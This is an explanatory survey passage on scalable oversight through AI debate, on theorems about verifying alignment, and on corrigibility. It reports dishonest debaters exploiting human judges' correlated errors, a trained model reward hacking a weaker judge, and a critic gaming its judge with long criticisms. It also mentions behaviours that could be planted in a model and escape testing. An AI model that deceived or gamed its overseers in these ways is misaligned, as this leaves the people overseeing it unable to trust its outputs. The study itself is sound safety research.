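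The proof uses another form of cross-examination. Suppose the judge would normally read the whole debate and reach a verdict through a calculation with a million simple logical steps. Alice writes out the result of every step, and Bob names one that he claims is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 20 bits, and then one bit each for the step's two inputs and Alice's result. The total is 23 bits, or about log₂m + 3 for a calculation with m steps. If Alice has made no mistake, any step that Bob names will pass the check.

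No method can do much better when the right answer depends on every bit of the input. The judge must then be able to reach all n bits across all possible debates. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ different places, so k must be at least log₂n. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure is the minimum. Their method would need about 43 bits, which is still tiny, if the judge's calculation took n² steps for an input of n bits. Raising that minimum even slightly would be a major result in circuit complexity. A proof that a problem in NP requires log₂n + 6 bits would imply that any circuit for the problem has at least 8n logic gates, and the best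 proven bound of this kind is about 5n.

Bits are a poor measure of human effort, however. "Is clause 614 fair?" has a one-bit answer, but a lawyer might need a day to find it. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the judge calculates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is an opaque AI model or has to consult people about their values. If the disputed step is a question for a person, the debate can reduce a huge task to that question, but the result depends on the person answering it correctly.

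### Errors that people share

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by UK AISI's alignment team, lists "good human input" among the conditions that debate needs. Unlike an oracle's answer, which depends only on the question, a person's answer can also depend on tiredness, the wording, and what the person already believes. Irving and colleagues raised the last of these problems in 2018 as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They expected debate to work well if judges were good enough, but didn't know whether people are.

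Random mistakes are fairly easy to deal with. If 11 people each have an independent 20% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority is wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But if all 11 get the same 20% of questions wrong, so does the majority. The second case may be closer to the truth, since UK AISI describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated over time and between judges.

An experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, shows how an AI system's answer can influence the person checking it. They gave 106 people 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that it was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got research suggestions from the model. The model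 was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. On average, their confidence in the model's answer rose, though it rose less when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it.

Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns, in which an opponent could have pointed out the contrary evidence. Expert judges might also have done better. But the result counts against treating people as a fixed oracle, because their judgments changed after the model gave its answer, and a judge in a debate also knows what each side is claiming.

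In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tried to build such errors into the theory, using the earlier assumption that people are wrong about only a small fraction ε of questions. Before a debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks up to this fraction of all questions. Whenever the debate relies on a person's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace it with any other answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up despite any set of errors on up to that fraction of questions.

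Bob's rule has to cover every possible question, so it is too long to write down. Irving suggested instead using a frozen copy of Bob, which the judge can ask about one question at a time. The judge can also try the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to predict a great deal about the coming debate, and Irving had no full solution to this.

The proposal resembles the robustness condition of Chen and colleagues, but they count errors among the answers that a computation uses, while Irving counts them among questions in general. Irving acknowledges that this creates a problem. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet. Trained debaters may ask very different questions, and a dishonest one gains by steering towards the 1%, so people could be wrong about most of the questions they are asked in a debate. The experiment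 with handwritten digits showed a similar effect on a small scale. With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem for AI systems that do safety research, because training pressure would leave mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

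Counting errors among the questions debaters actually ask would avoid this, and developers can observe those questions by running the trained systems. But people would then have to answer unfamiliar questions reliably, including ones an AI system may have chosen because people get them wrong.

In the discussion of Irving's proposal, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with people's answers. Another objection was that Bob's power to replace answers may be too strong. In a debate about whether a particular drug is safe, the relevant questions are far less than 1% of those people normally encounter, so Bob could replace the answers to all of them, and Alice could never win by relying on human judgment.

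On measurement, Irving replied that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes give better answers, which could be used to partly check everyone else's. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the method blocks useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much caution is possible without blocking useful work, and people may be wrong more often than ε.

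## Debates between AI systems with limited computing power

The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so if one makes a false argument, the other can always find the flaw. Real AI systems can't always do that. Researchers learned how much this limit matters from experiments in which people debated in place of AI systems.

### Physics questions and human debaters

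In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate on people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the design. Two debaters who understood a physics question well argued in front of a judge who didn't. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water.)

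The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not just a statistically detectable one. At first the debaters exchanged free text, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate often chose wrongly. Dishonest debaters dodged questions or pretended not to understand them.

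The team then made debaters split their arguments into short claims, with each round examining one claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters responded by reinterpreting their short claims whenever it suited them. To stop this, the team added cross-examination. (Strictly, this requires copies of the debater who answers, and nobody can copy a person, so the team designed substitutes, such as a game between two teams of two.)

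Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe a tactic that survived all these changes. To defend an answer that may be false, a debater can proceed as follows:

1. Find a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies your answer.
3. Defend the sub-claim in the same way, and keep going.

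After enough repetitions, a debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that they can support almost any claim. The debater doesn't need to know which steps are false. Barnes and Christiano could construct such obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 steps and one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the false one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 100 steps. If the judge checks one step at random, the correct argument always passes and the false one passes 99 times out of 100. Honest arguments about physics can also be long and depend on every step being right, so the judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long.

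### Knowing that a flaw exists without finding it

Arithmetic has a simpler example. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 4, so 15 must have smaller factors, and you know this without having found them. Similar tests quickly show that RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it has a factor no larger than its square root. Alice says that there is no factor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half. Bob knows that one of these statements is false. But if he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and find a factor in about 1,000 rounds.

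In the 2018 theorem, Bob can factor large numbers because he can search the whole range. The theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't cover the case where Bob lacks this ability.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI systems with limited computing power could use learned concepts to find their way through huge arguments. They came to think that we can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has the computing power to verify. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces what debate can settle from everything in PSPACE to problems in MA, the class where a fast checker that may toss coins can verify a written proof.

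They didn't expect the factoring example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to examine than a claim about some 10³⁰⁸ possible factors. They found no such obvious difference in the physics arguments. Barnes has since suggested that people may be able to construct obfuscated arguments only in recognisable circumstances, because the error has to be spread thinly over many steps. Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that "we don't have a good solution to this problem" and that it could affect any method of scalable oversight.

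### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge directly. Bob can find any wrong step by going through them all, and the judge then asks a person about that step alone. Alice can't use her argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write a line for each of the 10³⁰⁸ possible factors.

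The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. People answer a constant number of questions however long the argument is, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these results for people who always give the same answer to the same question, and extend them, under further assumptions, to people whose answers vary at random. They checked the main theorem for the random case with the proof checker Lean.

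Doubly-efficient debate suits legal contracts, since one misplaced comma can cost millions and an AI system can explain every clause in writing. But the method works only when an AI system can produce a complete argument that people could check line by line, given enough time. An AI system that writes a large program would have to explain why every part works, including the parts nobody doubts. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Doubly-efficient debate can't use this kind of knowledge.

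### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of debate that again allows large unexplained claims but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false answers. Alice then picks one sub-claim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and divides that sub-claim in turn. At the last level, a person judges the sub-claim. Alice scores points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points when the error is larger.

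Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that 90% is too low for one of them and a person then judges that sub-claim, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defeated an obfuscated argument by stating his uncertainty accurately.

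But a dishonest Bob can give the same probabilities when all ten sub-claims are true. An honest Alice then gains only 0.1 points, although Bob is completely wrong about the whole claim. If there were 1,000 sub-claims, she would gain 0.001. To make sure that honesty pays, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that small errors about sub-claims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

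Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρε,

however the errors are related to each other. If ten sub-claims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. If a conclusion depends on what the majority of studies found, and two thirds of them agree, ρ is about 4.

If Alice has only an unstable argument for a true claim, she will lose. Stability therefore limits what the method can be used for, but Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. (The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it.)

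The guarantee also holds only on average, so training would make Alice right about nearly all questions of the kind she was trained on, but not necessarily about any particular one. UK AISI's worry about systems that choose where to fail therefore applies here too.

Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's. By the theorem, for any Alice there is a Bob who can match her using only moderately more computing power. The proof constructs his probabilities so that Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, much as Dwork and colleagues did for predictions about patients. But the construction uses correct answers that nobody has, so developers would have to rely on training to find such a Bob. His size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

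### Checking a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her answers, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, without needing any idea which ones are false, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

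In the paper's example, an AI agent has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and fewer than half meet this condition, so at most 49 do. If Alice says 66 do, she must be lying about at least 17 of them. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, or about 1/4. With ten random checks, the probability rises to about 95%.

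If Alice says that only 50 papers meet the condition, she may be lying about just one. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding the lie. But he can point out that the conclusion depends on every one of them, and Alice then loses even if she is telling the truth.

For other ways of combining sub-claims, Bob has to work out the probability of picking each one. He gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the conclusion's sensitivity, which plays the same role as the stability number ρ. If Bob uses the weights that give this sum and picks sub-claims in proportion to them, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever errors have changed the conclusion. In the example with 66 papers, each paper has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about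 3.9.

Whether a paper is correct may depend on further sub-claims. If there are d levels, Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim at every level is at least 1/ρᵈ, so he needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to catch a lie reliably. Checking every sub-claim at the lowest level would take qᵈ checks. The table compares these numbers for three levels of the same form.

| How the conclusion depends on the sub-claims | ρ | ρ³ | q³ |
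|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, Alice says 66 are true | about 4 | 64 | 970,299 |
| Majority of 99, Alice says 50 are true | 50 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 970,299 | 970,299 |
| All 4 must be true | 4 | 64 | 64 |

In the first row, a single debate may have only a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, but about 190 debates have a 95% chance. A person answers one question at the end of each debate. The number of debates needed still rises quickly with depth, since 4¹⁰ is about a million.

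This protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question, unlike prover-estimator debate. An honest Alice who has a stable argument always wins, and an honest Bob has the same chance of catching a lie whatever Alice does. Neither debater has to adapt to the other, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier.

The protocol limits the depth of arguments as well as their sensitivity. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 has a sensitivity of only 2 at each level if she always divides the range in half. But she would need about 1,000 levels to reach single numbers, and Bob's chance of choosing the false half every time would be about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. She can't use the argument because the rules fix a much smaller number of levels in advance.

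Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better. Suppose every division in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the lowest-level questions are different. Then any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgment at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ times. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 95% chance of being right, that is at least 58 times. A method that asked fewer questions would rarely check some set of answers that could change the right verdict.

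This limit counts the judgments that Bob predicts for himself as well as those the judge asks for, and in doubly-efficient debate Bob has to go through the whole argument. The limit is therefore consistent with the earlier result that the judge in such a debate needs to ask only a constant number of questions.

The proof treats human judgment as an oracle, following Irving's heuristic. Under that assumption, no change to the rules of debate will make highly sensitive arguments of this form easy to check. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge, beyond the answers they give. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could assume as much as the proof of IP = PSPACE requires, but a weaker assumption might be enough. For example, a person who rejects one study because of a faulty method will probably reject others that use the same method, whereas an oracle's answers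 to similar questions may be unrelated. Li and colleagues also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

### Tests with AI debaters

Tests up to 2024 gave mixed results. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. It helped less when the judge could see everything, perhaps because some of the benefit had come from finding evidence rather than checking arguments.

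Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones when the judge can see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with five pairs of models, each made up of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the answer. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

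Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This fits Irving's remark, in the interview published in August 2026, that current models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges. Because the later rounds added so little, we can learn little from these results about protocols that follow an argument through many levels.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, judged the answers. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. Training on the known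 correct answers gave 77.3%. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, an extra round of debate compensated, so more rounds may help during training even if they don't help afterwards.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words. The theorems don't cover this failure, because an oracle gives the same answer no matter how much the debaters write.

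Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges in a study with 507 participants. The debates covered two-answer questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single AI system argued for one answer, their accuracy did not improve. Groups using weighted votes improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

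These are real improvements, but the results are well below the 90% that Barnes and Christiano's team had wanted. With AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not statistically significant. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

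### Whether real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement when people have to make imprecise judgments. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about robustness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important claims fall into two groups. Mathematical proofs fail if a single step is wrong, but a proof checker can verify them. Scientific claims usually rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence, so a few mistakes shouldn't matter.

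Barnes and Christiano were more pessimistic. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small enough or robust enough to check this way. Even their honest arguments about elementary physics often depended on many steps that all had to be right, and nobody could have passed them to a proof checker.

UK AISI's safety case for debate also has this form, because all four of its claims are necessary. If each of them rested on four further necessary claims, and each of those on four more, the lowest level would have 64 claims and the sensitivity would also be 64. As the last row of the table shows, debate would then save nothing compared with checking every claim.

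Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who supplies so many tests that the case for a program doesn't depend on any single one. Since Alice can win only with a stable argument, training would push her to look for one. But some true claims may have no stable argument that she can find, and the researchers list this as an open problem for both theory and experiments.

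Stability also doesn't help if the argument divides the question badly. Li and colleagues' protocol assumes that everyone agrees on the rule for combining sub-claims, and that people can easily check whether a division follows it. In the physics experiments, dishonest debaters often won by dividing the problem misleadingly and then making individually true statements. A majority of published papers could likewise support a statistical assumption because journals rejected the papers that didn't. Bob could check any number of published papers without finding a false statement, and the conclusion would still be wrong.

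## Arguments that alignment cannot be verified in general

Checking an AI system's answers one at a time doesn't show whether the next answer will be safe. Verifying the system itself before anyone uses it would be better, but several researchers have argued that no method can do this in general. Most of them rely on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which extends Turing's result about halting to almost every question about what programs do.

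### Rice's theorem

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system is a computer program.
2. Whether a program is harmless depends only on what it outputs for each input, not on how its code is written.
3. Some programs are harmless and others are not.
4. If a property depends only on a program's outputs, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. (This is Rice's theorem.)

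The conclusion is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is harmless.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm existed. For any program M and input i, you could write a program M′ that runs M on i and, if M ever stops, deletes all the user's files. If M runs forever, M′ never reaches the deletion and does nothing. So M′ is harmless exactly when M runs forever, and you could use the algorithm to find out whether M stops on i. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. The proof also works for other properties if you replace the deletion with a behaviour that has the property when doing nothing lacks it, or lacks the property when doing nothing has it.

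M′ can be just a few lines of code. For example, if M searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, deciding whether M′ is harmless means deciding whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

The most debatable premise is that alignment depends only on a program's outputs. A program that controls a car's brakes can compute the right command and still cause a crash by computing it too late, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover running time. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the premise precise by assuming a "judge", a computable function that takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. If nobody can write the judge, the theorem doesn't apply, but there is also no precise property to verify.

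### Conclusions about advanced AI

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used Turing's and Rice's theorems to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an AI system would harm people, or whether people could contain it. Fox disagreed in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which built a separate formalism for traits such as being contained or moral and concluded that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) still uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

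A language model on its own does a fixed amount of computation for each word it produces, so it can't run forever before the next word as M might. But companies now connect these models to computers that can run any code, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They describe an agent that has its computer run some program p and then, once p stops, run a dangerous program. The agent is unsafe exactly if p stops. They also show that no filter can recognise every rewritten version of a dangerous program without blocking harmless ones, because infinitely many programs do the same thing. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can decide whether it is safe, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

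### One program or all of them

These results apply to methods that must work for every program, and Melo and colleagues stress that "the keyword here is arbitrary". A developer only has to verify one program, or a class of programs they chose. For example, if M searches for an even prime above 2, it's easy to see that M will never find one and that M′ is therefore harmless, which is consistent with Rice's theorem.

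Developers can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but is always right when it answers "safe". A company that released only the systems this checker approved would be protected. By Rice's theorem, the checker must fail to approve some harmless programs, which the company would have to rewrite or discard. The theorem rules out a machine that accepts any program and always returns the correct verdict, but a regulator could require companies to submit only programs that an existing checker can handle.

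This reply is weaker for neural networks, because developers don't write them line by line, and training doesn't favour networks that are easy to verify. Even so, a network that accepts inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs. Testing it on every prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, would take more than 10²⁴⁰ runs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a test, but it would take too long to run.

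In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, but argues that this won't help with a system that rewrites itself. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next rewrite" and shows that no algorithm can decide it for every program. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

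That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a calculator replaces itself every day with a version that handles numbers one digit longer, and its developer proves once that every version outputs only numbers. The calculator's behaviour never stops changing, but that one proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that such a program isn't general, since he reserves that word for systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. But then the theorem only rules out certifying systems whose changes nobody has restricted.

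He also argues that a second AI system can't supervise the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. This would be a problem if the supervisor had to predict everything the first system might do, but scalable oversight doesn't require that. For example, you can check a factorization by multiplying the factors, without knowing anything about the program that found them.

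### Systems built to be verifiable

Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build AI systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training a system and trying to verify it afterwards. They present this as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had argued that building provably safe systems is the only way to make advanced AI controllable. They add that every system should be certain to halt.

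A guarantee that a program halts does not by itself make its alignment verifiable. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program M for n steps, and deletes the user's files if M has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it is harmless only if M never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. Verification is possible in the paper's main example because the inputs also have a fixed length, so there are only finitely many to check.

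Since checking every case would take far too long, one proposal is to filter the system's answers. If the judge rejects an answer, the system instead gives a standard one that the judge is known to accept. Every output then passes the judge, whatever the network has learned. But running the judge every time makes the system slower, and the standard answers make it less useful. The judge may also be hard to write. If the output is a bridge design, the judge has to determine whether the bridge would stand, which may be as hard as designing it.

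An agent that runs a model in a loop may never halt, even if each run of the model does. The 2024 preprint of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes either a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty for running too long that outweighs any possible reward. It suggests allowing about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. The paper acknowledges that limiting running time also limits what the system can do, and that halting makes alignment checkable but does not ensure it.

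A further difficulty with building from safe parts is that individually safe agents can be unsafe together, as Franco and Gershenson prove. They also cite an experiment in which a combination of language models produced vulnerable code in 43% of trials, compared with 3% for single models. A developer would therefore have to prove that each way of connecting the parts is safe too.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to verify something narrower than harmlessness. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the agent five goals in strict order of priority:

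1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The gaps between the priorities are so large that no amount of success at the task can make up for breaking a safety rule. In a one-step model, Nayebi proves that the best strategy for an agent with these priorities is corrigible. If the agent has learned the goals with small errors, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

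The drawback is that a person has to approve what the agent does. Nayebi also shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good. He proves that this agent won't do more harm than good on average if switching it off does no harm on average and the person switches it off whenever that is the better option. The proof therefore assumes that the person can tell when switching it off is better, which is the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. If an attacker can modify the agent, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. An auditor can efficiently check a limited number of future steps, but has to repeat the check after those steps.

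### Alignment as agreement

Even if verification is possible, people and AI systems may need to communicate a great deal before the systems know what people want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how much. Its model builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two rational people start from the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, their estimates must be equal. In 2005, Aaronson worked out how many messages such people need to exchange to agree approximately. Nayebi extends this to many agents, many objectives, and agents who start from different probabilities.

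Suppose three doctors and an AI system are discussing a patient. The patient is in one of D possible states, and each state has a score between 0 and 1 on each of M objectives, such as comfort and survival. Each of the N agents starts with its own probabilities for the states and some private information. The agents take turns announcing the score they expect on an objective, and update on what they hear. They are aligned if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

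Nayebi's general lower bound is that for some objectives and starting probabilities, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

The formula alone doesn't support this. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes, ignoring constant factors. The total becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives, M, does, for example if people need a separate objective for every possible state of the world. Whether human values are like that is an empirical question about people. The bound is also a worst-case bound, so it doesn't exclude a short description of the values people actually have.

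A stronger bound includes the number of states:

M · N² · (D · ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting probabilities are. If 50 yes-or-no facts describe the patient, D is about 10¹⁵. For one objective, two agents and ν = 0.1, the bound is then over 50 terabytes. It relies on three further assumptions:

- Each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor.
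- The agents' private information has a special structure, in which exactly one chain of possible confusions connects any two states.
- The agents first settle on common probabilities for the states, and only then work towards agreement about the score.

The last assumption is the most important for alignment. An AI system that wants to respect a patient's wishes doesn't have to share the patient's beliefs about every possible state. It could ask the patient to rate an operation from 0 to 1, to the nearest hundredth, and act on the answer, which takes about seven bits to send. Nayebi's agents can't do this, because each has to reach the score through its own probabilities. In a June 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi stated the principle that anything inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents should be avoided in practice. But ideal agents are not always the easiest case, because an ideal Bayesian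 has to be persuaded of a number that a person or a machine could accept from somebody else.

Agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, which creates a different problem. Two agents that differ only about a one-in-a-billion event need roughly a billion samples to notice. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, is inevitable when there are very many possible situations. A difference that rare hardly changes an average score, so it matters mainly when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating on the situations most important for safety. In a May 2025 talk, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, he made a similar point by contrasting making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant, since only the second needs close agreement.

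The paper also calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need about 10 to the power 10¹³ steps to agree on one objective while closely imitating ideal reasoners. This is an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that every method would take as long.

### Explanations in place of proofs

Testing can miss rare failures, and under cryptographic assumptions people could plant behaviours in a model that no efficient test can find. Proofs would cover every case, but nobody knows how to prove much about a large trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is looking for a method in between, called a heuristic argument. It uses a network's internal structure to estimate its behaviour, and treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. Such an argument can be wrong, but a machine could check that it follows the rules.

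This plan assumes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman turned a version of the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

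The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that you can always work backwards. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits. C has property P if it never turns an input whose last n bits are all 0 into an output whose last n bits are all 0. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that

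- for every C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V output 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such string exists.

Property P would be very unlikely in a circuit that scrambled its input at random. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten 0s, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of such cases is about 1,024, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, or about e to the power −2ⁿ in general. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns final 0s into 1s. The conjecture is roughly that every circuit with the property has some reason of this kind, and that the reason is short enough for V to check.

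The calculation relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that deep random circuits can be treated as truly random. Jacob Hilton of ARC has said that if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits had property P, ARC would have to abandon the conjecture, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

V is allowed to make mistakes that a proof checker can't make. Take a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. By the same calculation, it has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such circuit that has P, and if the untouched bits are the circuits' only notable structure, it will probably accept the other 63% as well. The conjecture permits this because such circuits are a tiny share of random circuits. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity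 theorists doubt that equality, which would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

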